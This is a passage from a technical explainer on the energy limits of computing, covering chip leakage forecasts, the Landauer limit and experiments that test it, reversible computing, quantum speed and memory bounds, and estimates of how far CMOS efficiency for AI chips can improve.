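where A is the fraction of gates that switch in each cycle, C their total capacitance, f the clock speed and I the leakage current. The first term is the power used for switching and the second is the power lost to leakage. Butts and Sohi, in *A Static Power Model for Architects*, published in 2000, expected leakage to account for half the total within three generations of chips. Kim and colleagues, working from the industry's official roadmap, projected that it would overtake switching once the smallest features shrank below 65 nanometres, which happened a few years later.

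Leakage did not overtake switching as the main use of power in chips. Ho and colleagues cite a 2013 analysis in which switching still used most of the power, and a 2014 study of an AI chip design that put leakage below 2 percent.

They give much of the credit to FinFETs, which became common in the 2010s. In an older, flat transistor, the gate sits on top of the channel that carries the current. In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped around three sides, so the gate can shut the current off more completely. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion of the older transistors would leak 520 watts, not far below the 700 watts that an entire H100 draws. The same number of FinFETs designed for very low power would leak about 0.01 watts, though those in a fast AI chip will leak more.

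FinFETs cannot be the whole explanation, because Intel first sold chips with them in 2012, several years after the industry had passed 65 nanometres. Two earlier remedies had already reduced leakage, and Kim and colleagues had described both. One was a better insulator under the gate. The old insulating layer had become so thin that electrons tunnelled through it, and new "high-k" materials allowed a thicker layer to do the same job. Kim and colleagues thought these materials could bring that kind of leakage under control by 2010, and Intel introduced them in 2007. The other remedy was to give most transistors a high threshold voltage and use fast, leaky ones only in the few circuits that set the chip's speed.

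Engineers also avoided the ruinous leakage that forecasters had correctly predicted lower voltages would cause. They stopped steadily lowering the voltage and accepted slower gains in efficiency. This design limit ended Dennard scaling, but chips kept improving at a lower rate.

### Frank's forecasts, two decades later

In slides from September 2004, Frank described three limits on the energy of a switching event and estimated how long it would be before chips reached each one. He repeated the limits that November in *Nanocomputing Technology Requirements* (Frank, 2004).

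| Limit | Energy | Improvement left in 2004 | Years left | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage in ordinary transistors | about 5 attojoules | 10-fold | 4–8 | 2008–2012 |
| Reliability (heat must not flip bits at random) | about 0.4 attojoules | 100-fold | 8–15 | 2012–2019 |
| Landauer limit | about 0.003 attojoules | 10,000-fold | 15–30 | 2019–2034 |

The first is a design limit, which Frank described as probably not fundamental. The second applies to any device that holds a bit in place with an energy barrier, although he thought special ways of erasing bits might avoid losing that energy. The Landauer limit is the physical limit on erasing bits.

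The H100 allows a rough check. It draws 700 watts, and its 80 billion transistors run at 1.83 billion cycles per second, which comes to about 5 attojoules per transistor per cycle. Ho and colleagues estimate that around 10 percent of transistors switch in a typical cycle, so each switch uses about 50 attojoules. Perhaps half of that or more charges the wires between transistors, which Frank's figures left out. On this estimate, the H100's transistors are still a few times above his leakage limit, a decade after the latest date he gave for reaching it. They are much further from the reliability limit, and roughly 10,000 times above the Landauer limit. Chips are thus an example of a technology that slowed down long before reaching its physical limit.

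Frank's dates were too early mainly because he expected progress to continue at its old speed. His paper the following year, *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing*, equated a 100-fold gain with about ten years of progress, or a doubling every 1.5 years. At the slower rate since 2000, a 100-fold gain takes 18 years, which postpones the limits he warned about. To date a limit, a forecaster has to know both how far away it is and how fast the technology is approaching it, and a mistake about the speed is not evidence against the limit itself.

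The same paper estimated the maximum efficiency of 2005 technology for double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic. A bit consisted of about 10,000 electrons, each with an energy of about one electronvolt, or about 10^−15 joules in total. One double-precision operation took about 100,000 logic operations, or 10^−10 joules. Even a chip that did nothing but arithmetic could therefore achieve at most about 10^10 FLOP per joule, or 10 GigaFLOP/s per watt.

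Nvidia's specifications give the H100 a peak of 67 trillion double-precision operations per second, or about 96 GigaFLOP/s per watt. JEDI, a supercomputer in Germany built with closely related chips, achieved 73 GigaFLOP/s per watt in the Green500 efficiency ranking of November 2024, counting the power used by the rest of the machine. Both figures are well above Frank's maximum, but they don't refute it, because it was for the transistors of 2005. Ho and colleagues add that without a stated margin of error for Frank's figure, nobody can tell whether later chips are consistent with it.

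In his slides a year earlier, Frank put the energy of a typical switching event at 10^−16 joules, a tenth of his later figure. This implies a maximum of 100 GigaFLOP/s per watt, compared with 10 under the later figure. The H100 almost matches the higher estimate and is about ten times the lower one. The slides also mention Blue Gene/L, then one of the world's most powerful supercomputers, which managed about 0.2 GigaFLOP/s per watt. Real machines were therefore at least 50 times less efficient than the estimated maximum, and engineers could make large gains by reducing overheads as well as by improving transistors.

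Frank also wrote that conventional chips could gain another factor of 100 by 2015 by cutting the number of electrons per bit to about 100, and a further factor of 100 by 2025 by cutting it to one. Raw performance would then plateau unless computers began to recover the energy of their signals. On that schedule, double-precision efficiency would have peaked at around 100,000 GigaFLOP/s per watt, about a thousand times that of the H100.

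Double precision has also become a poor guide to progress because AI does not need it. Nvidia's B200 draws more power than its predecessor, the H100, but performs only about 40 trillion double-precision operations per second, so by that measure alone chips would seem to have passed their peak. Most of the engineering effort has gone into shorter formats such as 16-bit numbers, with which the H100 reaches about 1,400 GigaFLOP/s per watt. As with the cathode-ray monitors, progress slowed on a measure that most buyers had stopped caring about.

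### A forecast based on memory

In one of several scenarios in the 2023 Asterisk article, memory limits the growth of AI training. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory, and memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move, had grown only 30-fold in 20 years. If that trend continued, and companies did not let the time spent on memory more than double, the computation used to train the largest AI systems could grow no more than threefold by 2030. According to the article, better memory or better algorithms could loosen this constraint.

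Training compute exceeded the threefold limit in less than three years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with about 5 × 10^26, or 25 times as much. Companies had bought chips with faster stacked memory, which the article described as expensive and hard to cool, and used many more chips at once. Each chip has its own memory, so total bandwidth can grow much faster than the bandwidth of any single chip.

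Two other forecasts in the article are not yet due. One is that manufacturers will reach the limits of printing circuits with light around 2029, and the other is that transistor gates will reach a minimum length of 4 to 5 nanometres by 2030. The "3 nanometre" chips already on sale do not disprove the second forecast, because that number is a trade name. Ho and colleagues put the spacing between neighbouring gates on such chips at about 48 nanometres.

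### Which remedies worked

Leakage and memory bandwidth were real obstacles, and the forecasters understood the physics or engineering behind them. Their forecasts were wrong because they extended one trend and assumed that designers would not change their approach. This is a reason to distrust predicted dates for design limits, particularly when a large industry has a financial interest in getting around them, but it does not apply to physical limits.

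Past records are much less useful for predicting whether a new design will arrive in time. Frank's 2004 slides listed possible remedies for the leakage limit, including FinFETs, high-k insulators, refrigerated chips, circuits that recover their energy, and switches based on electron spin, superconductors or moving parts. The first two are now standard in advanced chips, while none of the others has entered mainstream processors. Engineers could not tell from the trend in switching energy up to 2004 which remedies would succeed, so they had to build and test the devices to find out.

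## The thermodynamic and quantum limits on computation

Thermodynamics requires a computer to release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit, a step that every ordinary computer performs. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived this limit in 1961. His argument assumes only a memory with two states and the second law of thermodynamics, so it holds for transistors, magnets and devices that nobody has yet invented.

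### Deriving the Landauer limit

Imagine a particle in a landscape of two valleys with a ridge between them. The particle stores a 0 when it sits in the left valley and a 1 when it sits in the right one. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, derive the limit for such a memory as follows:

1. Before the erasure, the particle is equally likely to be in either valley. The entropy of a system with W equally likely states is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. The memory's entropy is therefore k ln 2.
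2. Erasing the bit means moving the particle to the left valley wherever it started. Two possible states have become one, so the memory's entropy has fallen to k ln 1, which is zero.
3. By the second law, the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings cannot fall on average. The surroundings must therefore gain at least k ln 2.
4. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q. The erasure must therefore release heat of at least kT ln 2.

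At 300 K, this comes to 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

A better mechanism for merging the two states would still produce the heat. *Fundamental Energy Limits and Reversible Computing Revisited* (Frank, 2017) traces the limit to the reversibility of the basic laws of physics, which means that two different states of an isolated system never become the same state. When a memory loses the information about whether it held a 0 or a 1, that information passes into the motion of the surrounding atoms, where nobody can recover it.

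Computers lose information in this sense whenever they discard an operation's inputs and the output isn't enough to recover them. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise, so an output of 0 could have come from three pairs of inputs. Frank's general rule is that the minimum heat is proportional to the fall in the stored data's entropy. If the inputs are random, two bits of entropy enter the gate and 0.81 bits leave it, so the gate loses 1.19 bits. There is no minimum heat for resetting a bit whose value is already certain.

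The limit is proportional to temperature, so cooling a computer from room temperature (300 K) to 3 K lowers it by a factor of 100. But even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 K to 300 K, which cancels the gain exactly.

Memories whose two states differ in size are an apparent exception. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an experiment in which a particle had one wide valley and one narrow one, and erasing the bit took less than kT ln 2 of work on average. The second law still holds because moving the particle into the wider valley lets it spread out, which offsets part of the entropy that the erasure removes. Squeezing it back into the narrow valley later takes extra work that makes up the difference.

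### Tests on single bits

For half a century nobody could measure so little heat. In 2012 Bérut and colleagues built the two-valley memory from a silica bead two micrometres wide in water. They trapped the bead with a laser that jumped between two points 10,000 times a second. At full laser power the ridge was more than 8 kT high, and the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds to cross it by chance. To erase the bit, they lowered the ridge to about 2.2 kT, moved the water so that its drag pushed the bead into the chosen valley, and raised the ridge again. They calculated the heat from the drag force and the bead's recorded path, and averaged it over a few hundred runs.

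Slower erasures released less heat. Bérut and colleagues fitted the formula A + B/τ to their results, where τ is the duration, and found that an infinitely slow erasure would release 0.72 kT, the value of A. The theoretical value is 0.69 kT, and each measurement had an error of about 0.15 kT. The second law restricts only the average heat, so individual runs can release less than the limit. Some did, and a few even absorbed heat, because random kicks from water molecules did part of the work.

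The bead sometimes ended in the wrong valley, which complicates the result. An erasure that succeeds with probability p has a lower limit:

kT × [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

At a success rate of 80 percent, the minimum heat is only 0.19 kT. Bérut and colleagues therefore averaged the heat over successful runs alone, which they considered a reasonable approximation when nearly all runs succeed. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) used no laser. The experimenters tracked a particle and continually pushed it as if it were in a landscape with two valleys, so they could choose the landscape's shape freely.

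In *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits*, Hong, Lambson and colleagues (2014) used magnets less than 100 nanometres across, which are much closer to a computer's memory than a bead in water because hard disks also store bits magnetically. Each magnet stored a bit by pointing one way or the other along its long axis. A magnetic field across that axis removed the barrier between the two directions, and a second field along it pushed the magnet towards the direction representing 1. The researchers observed about 10,000 magnets at a time with a laser and calculated the energy loss from how the magnetisation responded to the fields.

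In a 2016 study by Hong and colleagues, five trials at 300 K gave an average of 6.1 ± 1.4 zeptojoules per bit (a zeptojoule is 10^−21 joules), about twice the limit. A second set of runs gave 4.2 ± 0.9 zeptojoules. The researchers attributed the excess mainly to magnets misaligned by about one degree. Their figures leave out the energy needed to generate the magnetic fields, which a working memory device would also have to supply.

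More recent tests have come closer to the limit. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, used a cantilever, a tiny springy strip that vibrates about 1,090 times a second, and created the two valleys with electric forces. Erasures lasting about 0.2 seconds reached the limit with an uncertainty of 1 percent. The paper also cites tests with electrical circuits and quantum systems that approached the limit when the erasure was slow. These experiments show that real devices can get very close to the limit, which the derivation leaves open. No experiment can prove that a lower bound holds for every device, so the limit itself rests on the second law.

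### The cost of speed and reliability

For slow erasures, theory and experiment agree on the average work needed:

W = kT × (ln 2 + B/τ)

Here B is a time that depends on the device, about 8 seconds for the bead and 4 milliseconds for the cantilever. To stay within 10 percent of the limit, the bead therefore needs about two minutes per erasure and the cantilever about 56 milliseconds.

The formula fails for the cantilever when an erasure takes less than about two milliseconds, because the heat has no time to escape. The trapped heat increases the cantilever's random motion, and in the ideal case the erasure takes at least kT of work instead of 0.69 kT. At this speed, the work also depends heavily on how the experimenters move the valleys. Barros and colleagues trained neural networks to find better sequences of movements, which cut the work for an erasure lasting one vibration to a quarter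 of what a simple sequence needed.

A computer that erases each bit in a nanosecond could approach the Landauer limit only if fast erasure took far less extra energy than it has in laboratory experiments with beads and cantilevers. *Finite-Time Processes In Quantum Thermodynamics* (2024) derives this extra energy for a single quantum particle in strong contact with its surroundings. It depends on the Planckian time, ħ/kT (where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π), which is the shortest time in which a system can reach thermal equilibrium. At 300 K the Planckian time is about 25 femtoseconds, or 25 millionths of a nanosecond, so a nanosecond erasure would use less than a thousandth of kT more energy than a slow one. In another theoretical model, *Approaching the Landauer Bound without Slowing Down* (2024) finds that the energy needed for fast erasure falls towards the limit as more parts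 store the bit together. The large penalties for speed in the laboratory therefore come from the devices used in those experiments, not from a fundamental limit.

Storing a bit reliably also takes energy, because random thermal motion can push it over the barrier. The average time before this happens grows exponentially with the barrier's height. In the bead experiment, raising the ridge from 2.2 to 8 kT lengthened this time about 300-fold, close to the predicted factor of e^5.8, or 330. By the same rule, keeping the bead in place for ten years would require a ridge of about 20 kT.

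Engineers often assume that limiting a logic circuit to one error in R operations requires a signal energy of kT ln R. One error in 10^20 would then require 46 kT, 66 times the Landauer limit. Frank points out that nobody has proved this rule in general, and that even where it holds, the computer need not lose the energy. The cantilever's barrier was 12.5 kT high, but erasing its bit slowly took only about 0.7 kT, because the experimenters lowered the barrier before moving the bit and raised it afterwards. Reliability sets a design limit for circuits that discard their signal energy at each switch, as ordinary chips do.

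### From erasures to AI arithmetic

AI developers count arithmetic operations rather than erasures. Tom Davidson estimated the number of erasures per operation in Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which Forethought describes as a rough research note. An operation on two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit number, so it loses about 8 bits. Davidson added a little for intermediate steps and rounded the total to 10 erasures. At 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule, the limit is 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. He put today's chips at about 10^13 FLOP per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude below that limit.

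His figure for today's chips overstates the efficiency of some of them. The H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, reaching about 2.8 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, which is seven orders of magnitude below the limit. Most of this gap arises because ordinary circuits discard signals with energies of tens of thousands of kT.

GPT-4's training, at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, shows how low the bound is:

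2 × 10^25 FLOP ÷ (3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule) ≈ 670,000 joules ≈ 0.2 kilowatt-hours

That is about enough energy to bring two litres of water to the boil. At 10^13 FLOP per joule, the same training run takes about 560,000 kilowatt-hours.

The weakest step in the conversion is the number of erasures per operation. Ordinary circuits erase far more than 10 bits per operation because they overwrite the output of every gate. A textbook circuit for multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers has 64 AND gates and 56 small adders, or about 320 gates. If each gate erases one bit per multiplication, the maximum falls to about 10^18 FLOP per joule. Frank's 2005 estimate of 100,000 logic operations per FLOP would lower it much further, though it was for 64-bit operations.

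The number of erasures per operation can also be much smaller than 10. AI systems spend most of their operations multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, and they use each number many times. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes about two billion operations and turns two million numbers into one million. With 8-bit numbers, a computer that discarded the inputs only at the end would have to erase about 8 million bits, or 0.004 bits per operation.

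| Erasures per operation | Basis | Maximum FLOP per joule | Orders of magnitude above 10^13 | Minimum energy for GPT-4's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | Large matrices, inputs discarded at the end | 9 × 10^22 | 9.9 | 0.00006 kWh |
| 10 | Davidson's estimate | 3 × 10^19 | 6.5 | 0.2 kWh |
| 320 | Textbook 8-bit multiplier | 10^18 | 5.0 | 5 kWh |
| 100,000 | Frank's count for 64-bit numbers | 3 × 10^15 | 2.5 | 1,600 kWh |

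Davidson's maximum assumes a computer that discards its inputs after each operation, so it is not strictly a physical limit. To reach the figure in the first row, a computer would have to carry out two billion operations without erasing anything.

### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit does not apply to one-to-one operations, which lose no information because the input can be worked out from the output. Flipping a bit is one such operation, and so is AND if the computer keeps the inputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits, leaves two unchanged, and flips the third if the other two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again returns it to 0. Any logic circuit can be built from Toffoli gates.

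Keeping the inputs fills the memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would release the heat that the computer had avoided. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed how to clear them without erasing anything:

1. Run the calculation forwards and keep every intermediate result.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory. This loses no information, because the memory was known to be blank.
3. Run the calculation backwards, which returns each intermediate result to the blank state it started from.

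The computer is left with the input and the answer. This takes about twice as many steps, and a calculation of a million steps needs room for a million intermediate results.

Bennett later found a way to use less memory. The computer runs the first half of the calculation and saves a snapshot, runs the second half, and then runs the first half backwards to clear the snapshot. It can divide each half the same way, then each quarter, and so on. A calculation of about a million steps (2^20) then needs only 21 snapshots at a time, but it takes about 3.5 billion steps (3^20). Versions that keep more snapshots take fewer steps. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) states that reversible computing multiplies the memory needed by only a constant factor. This understates the memory needed for Bennett's scheme, in which the number of snapshots grows slowly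 with the length of the calculation.

Errors prevent the heat from falling to zero. To correct an error, a computer must remove the information about what went wrong and eventually erase it. Reilly and Lloyd show that the minimum heat therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps. If one step in a million goes wrong, the computer must erase only about 0.00002 bits per step, roughly 50,000 times less than if it erased one bit at every step.

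Frank's *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) cites experimental support from researchers who moved charge slowly through a resistor without erasing any known information. The energy loss was far below the Landauer limit of kT ln 2. His 2017 slides also report simulations of logic made from rotating, molecule-sized parts, which nobody can yet manufacture. At 100 million cycles per second, each cycle lost about 4 × 10^−26 joules, 74,000 times less than the Landauer limit.

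In his 2014 Nature review, *Limits on fundamental limits to computation*, Markov doubted that reversible logic would save much energy in ordinary chips. By his account, 30 to 60 percent of their energy goes into wires and the amplifiers along them. These only carry bits, which is already a reversible operation, so replacing the logic would not reduce their losses. This objection applies to chips with reversible logic but ordinary signals. Frank wants circuits that also recover the energy of their signals instead of turning it into heat, which would save far more than the last kT ln 2.

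### Attempts to bound learning itself

A limit on arithmetic does not directly limit AI, because a better algorithm may reach the same result with fewer operations. Several recent papers therefore look for a minimum energy for learning that holds for any algorithm.

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, measure learning as the number of bits about the world that a learner gains and keeps in its memory. They combine two established results. One, which Goldt and Seifert published in 2017, relates the information that a learner takes from its data to the entropy it produces. The other is that a learner cannot gain more information about the world than it gains about the data. Together these give:

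bits learned ≤ heat released / (kT ln 2)

At room temperature the maximum is 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule. This limit is a theorem that assumes the temperature is constant, the learner and its data never change at the same instant, and the learner's memory has the same entropy at the end as at the start.

Takahashi and Hayashi also prove that the bound fails if we don't count the energy needed to prepare blank memory. A learner given n blank bits from outside could then copy n bits of information into them reversibly, releasing arbitrarily little heat. Including the preparation energy restores the limit.

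Even where the theorem applies, it has no practical effect on AI. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters can store at most 1.6 × 10^13 bits. At maximum efficiency, filling it with knowledge would take about 5 × 10^−8 joules, the energy a one-watt lamp uses in 50 billionths of a second.

Takahashi and Hayashi suggest that a system's heat sets a single budget for learning about the world and controlling it. They offer this as a yardstick and do not claim to have proved it. They also compare two open language models, Pythia 410M and Pythia 1B. The larger one predicted text better by about 0.45 bits per token (a word or part of a word) and took about 4.4 × 10^9 joules more to train. Over a test text of a billion tokens, this comes to about 0.1 bits per joule. That is 21 orders of magnitude below the theorem's maximum, but the comparison means little because a test text ten times as long would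 give ten times as many bits for the same training energy.

In their formula for the returns to training energy, each extra joule yields less improvement as models grow. They attribute this to algorithms and engineering losses, since current systems are far too inefficient for thermodynamics to be the cause. Returns are therefore diminishing even though no physical limit is near.

In *Information Physics of Intelligence*, Xu and Li (2025) go further and claim that any system must release at least kT ln 2 of heat for every bit it represents without loss. From this they argue that, beyond some point, an AI system should compute an answer afresh instead of storing it. Their proof starts from an assumption about energy multiplied by time and then substitutes kT ln 2, which is an energy, so the conclusion does not follow. The claim also conflicts with the reversible copying that Takahashi and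 Hayashi describe, which stores bits with almost no heat. It is at best a conjecture about some kinds of machine. Xu and Li also write that large language models are rapidly approaching physical limits, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of six or seven orders of magnitude.

*The Finite-Time Exergy Limit of Computation* (Potapov, 2026), a single-author preprint, adds the energy lost to speed and leakage to the energy needed for erasure. For one projected AI chip, it calculates a best clock speed of 2.36 gigahertz and a maximum of 16.1 gigahertz. These figures depend on the assumed chip and cooling, so they estimate the limit of that design, although the preprint presents its method as giving the speed limit of any computer that releases heat.

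### Quantum limits on speed and memory

The Landauer limit concerns the energy that a computer turns into heat. Quantum mechanics adds a limit that depends on the energy a computer contains. In the 1990s Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy can move from one distinguishable state to another at most

4E / h

times per second, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. One electronvolt, about the energy of a chemical bond, allows roughly 10^15 changes per second.

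Markov writes that quantum mechanics rules out computing with zero energy. Frank agrees that a faster computer must contain more energy, but stresses that it need not lose that energy. Similarly, spinning a flywheel faster takes more energy, but most of it is recoverable. The Margolus–Levitin theorem therefore sets no minimum on the energy a calculation must dissipate.

In 2000 Seth Lloyd applied the theorem to an imaginary one-kilogram computer. By E = mc², the computer contains 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit, mc²/h, which gives 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram.

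Memory has a limit too. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein showed that a region of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light. For one kilogram within a radius of 10 centimetres, this is 2.6 × 10^42 bits. Only a black hole would reach the Bekenstein bound. Lloyd's own estimate for a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre was about 2 × 10^31 bits. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, or 6.4 × 10^11 bits.

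Nobody knows how to build anything like Lloyd's computer. It would have to turn all its mass into energy and compute with that energy at several hundred million degrees. Reilly and Lloyd also consider using a black hole as a computer. They conclude that correcting its errors appears physically intractable, because the number of operations it performs over its lifetime far exceeds the number of bits it can store, leaving no room for the entropy its errors create.

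Under the quantum speed limit, even a signal with an energy of only kT ln 2 could change state 1.7 × 10^13 times per second, about 9,000 times the clock speed of the H100. Conventional computers would therefore have problems with heat and reliability long before they reached this limit. The limit for Lloyd's one-kilogram computer is even further from current hardware. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If each FLOP took 1,000 elementary operations, Lloyd's computer would finish the training in about 10^−21 seconds.

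## Engineering estimates of how far ordinary chips can improve

Real chips use far more energy than the thermodynamic minimum because they have to switch transistors reliably, charge the wires between them and fetch numbers from memory. There is a limit to how much engineers can reduce this energy use without changing how chips work. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient CMOS chips could become if engineers optimised them for energy above all else.

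They defined CMOS chips narrowly, as digital chips that represent bits by electric charge, keep memory separate from logic, and turn almost all of each signal's energy into heat. This excludes optical links, carbon nanotubes, computing inside the memory, and reversible logic, so their ceiling is a limit on this kind of design.

### The energy of one operation

The estimate adds the energy used by transistors to the energy used by wires:

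energy per operation = (switch energy × switches) + (wire capacitance × wire length × wires × voltage²)

Capacitance here is per metre of wire. Ho and colleagues left out leakage, which they calculated would be negligible in the best FinFETs. They also left out the brief short circuits that happen while a transistor switches, which would raise the total by a factor of 1.5 at most. They assumed 4-bit numbers to get an optimistic figure, since researchers have proposed ways to train AI systems with them.

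Nobody knows the best value that engineers could reach for each quantity, so Ho and colleagues gave each one a range. The geometric midpoint in the last column is the square root of the product of the lowest and highest values.

| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^−20 J | 10^−18 J | 1.73 × 10^−19 J |
| Switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 | 300 |
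| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^−11 F | 2 × 10^−10 F | 6.3 × 10^−11 F |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | 0.245 V |

The range for switch energy comes from earlier studies of how much energy a transistor needs if heat is not to flip it by accident. (The paper gives the Landauer limit at 300 K as 4 × 10^−21 joules, which is kT and not kT ln 2. The slip does not affect the result.)

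Ho and colleagues based their estimate of the number of switches per operation on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers with about 300 transistors. If a tenth of them switch in a typical cycle, one operation takes 30 switches. The upper estimate assumes ten times as many transistors, to allow for control circuits, with nearly all of them switching. A tenfold overhead in transistors is realistic, since the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a cycle. Even if only a third of those work on 16-bit arithmetic, that third is about ten times the 4,800 transistors that a simple 16-bit multiplier needs.

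The estimate of wire length is based on the H100's power use of 700 watts. If all of that power went into charging wires, each switch would charge about 240 nanometres of wire, five times the 48-nanometre spacing between gates on the most advanced chips of the time. The estimate assumes the same ratio for gate spacings from 38 nanometres, which the industry expects by 2037, down to 2.5 nanometres, about five times the width of the repeating unit in a silicon crystal.

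The capacitance of a metre of wire has hardly changed since 2007. Better insulation between wires would lower it by a factor of about four at most, and many of the candidate materials are too brittle to survive manufacturing. Wider spacing would also lower it, but signals would have to travel farther. Ho and colleagues allowed for a tenfold reduction, which they called optimistic.

Voltage matters most because the wire energy depends on its square. In theory a transistor can still switch at 36 millivolts, but it would carry only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy saving. In studies of small circuits, energy per operation was lowest at around 0.2 volts. Below that, the extra energy lost to leakage exceeds the saving from the lower voltage. In another study that Ho and colleagues cite, the proposed practical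 minimum is 0.5 volts, with 0.2 to keep leakage acceptable and 0.3 to deliver enough current.

At the midpoints, the calculation runs as follows:

transistors: 1.73 × 10^−19 J × 300 ≈ 5.2 × 10^−17 J

wires: 6.3 × 10^−11 F/m × 4.9 × 10^−8 m × 300 × (0.245 V)² ≈ 5.5 × 10^−17 J

The midpoints add up to about 1.07 × 10^−16 joules per operation, or 9.3 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues also drew values at random from across the ranges many times, and the geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. This is about half the midpoint figure, mainly because in most draws one of the two energy terms is much larger than the other and makes up most of the total.

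The standard deviation of the results was 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. The range within one standard deviation is about 9 × 10^14 to 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP per joule.

The paper's table of parameters wrongly lists the efficiency limit from wires alone as 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP per joule. The parameters in the same table give 2.4 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^19. The upper figure looks like a misprint, because elsewhere the paper puts the most optimistic case for wires at roughly 10^19.

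To compare the ceiling with the H100, Ho and colleagues had to convert it from 4-bit to 16-bit numbers. A simple multiplier needs about 16 times as many gates when the numbers are four times as long, so they divided the ceiling by 16 and got 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule. That is 207 times the H100's efficiency of about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. They estimated a 50 percent chance that progress will end before reaching this ceiling.

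### Why the ceiling is so far below the Landauer limit

Davidson used the Landauer limit to derive a maximum of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, which is about 6,400 times the ceiling for CMOS.

Reliability accounts for the largest part of the difference. The midpoint energy for a switch is 60 times kT ln 2, and an ordinary chip loses all of it. An operation also takes about 300 switches at the midpoint, 30 times the 10 erasures that Davidson assumed. The wires then double the energy. These factors multiply to roughly 3,700, and most of the remaining difference is the gap between the midpoint calculation and the random draws.

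The comparison understates the gap because Davidson's figure was for 8-bit numbers. A 4-bit operation would lose about half as many bits, so at equal precision the gap is about twice as wide.

None of these factors is a law of nature. Reversible circuits that recover their signal energy could avoid most of these losses, but they fall outside the definition Ho and colleagues used.

### Ten times left, or two hundred

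The semiconductor industry's own forecast is far more modest. Its International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, in the 2022 edition that Ho and colleagues quote, expects the spacing between gates to shrink from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. It puts the supply voltage at 0.6 volts, down from about 0.7, and expects no fall in the capacitance of a metre of wire. The energy for charging a wire would then fall by a factor of

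(48/38) × (0.7/0.6)² ≈ 1.7

which is a roughly twofold gain at the level of a single gate in 15 years.

Frank and Edwards (2025) also see little room left in conventional chips. Frank now works for a company that develops reversible chips, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion. It is still consistent with the H100's energy use of around 50 attojoules per switch, which is only about ten times the leakage limit of about 5 attojoules that Frank gave in 2004.

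Ho and colleagues' formula can produce either answer. The table below starts from the roadmap's values for 2037, then changes one assumption at a time to the midpoint of the researchers' range for it. Every row assumes 300 switches per operation.

| Assumption | Maximum 4-bit FLOP per joule | Multiple of the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap values for 2037 (0.6 V, 190 nm of wire per switch) | 2.4 × 10^14 | 11 |
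| Voltage falls to 0.245 V | 1.4 × 10^15 | 61 |
| Wire per switch also shrinks to 49 nm | 4.4 × 10^15 | 196 |
| Capacitance per metre also falls to a third | 9.3 × 10^15 | 415 |

The estimate that chips can improve another tenfold assumes the voltages and dimensions that manufacturers expect to achieve, while the 200-fold estimate assumes that voltage can fall by more than half and that wires can shrink to a quarter of the length in the roadmap. Ho and colleagues think physics permits both changes, but no manufacturer has a plan for them.

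Even the elevenfold gain in the first row is uncertain. About a factor of three comes from needing fewer switches, since the H100 uses the equivalent of about 900 for a 4-bit operation, three times the number in the table. The rest depends on the wire length, which Ho and colleagues calculated as if the H100 ran at 1 volt. At 0.7 volts, the figure they give elsewhere for current chips, the same method yields wires twice as long, and the gain falls to about fivefold.

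Lowering the voltage also has an economic cost, because it makes transistors slower. Ho and colleagues report that an H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, while the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If a lower voltage halved both the chip's speed and its energy per operation, a buyer would have to spend another $30,000 on a second chip to do the same work, and would save $1,500 of electricity. Few customers will want the most energy-efficient chip that physics allows until chips become much cheaper or electricity much more expensive.

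Energy efficiency will matter more as chips get cheaper. At the same prices, an H100 costs $33,000 to buy and run. If factories could make it for nothing, that would fall to $3,000, a factor of 11. Any further fall in the cost of computation would have to come from cheaper electricity or more operations per joule.

### A forecast from the size of transistors

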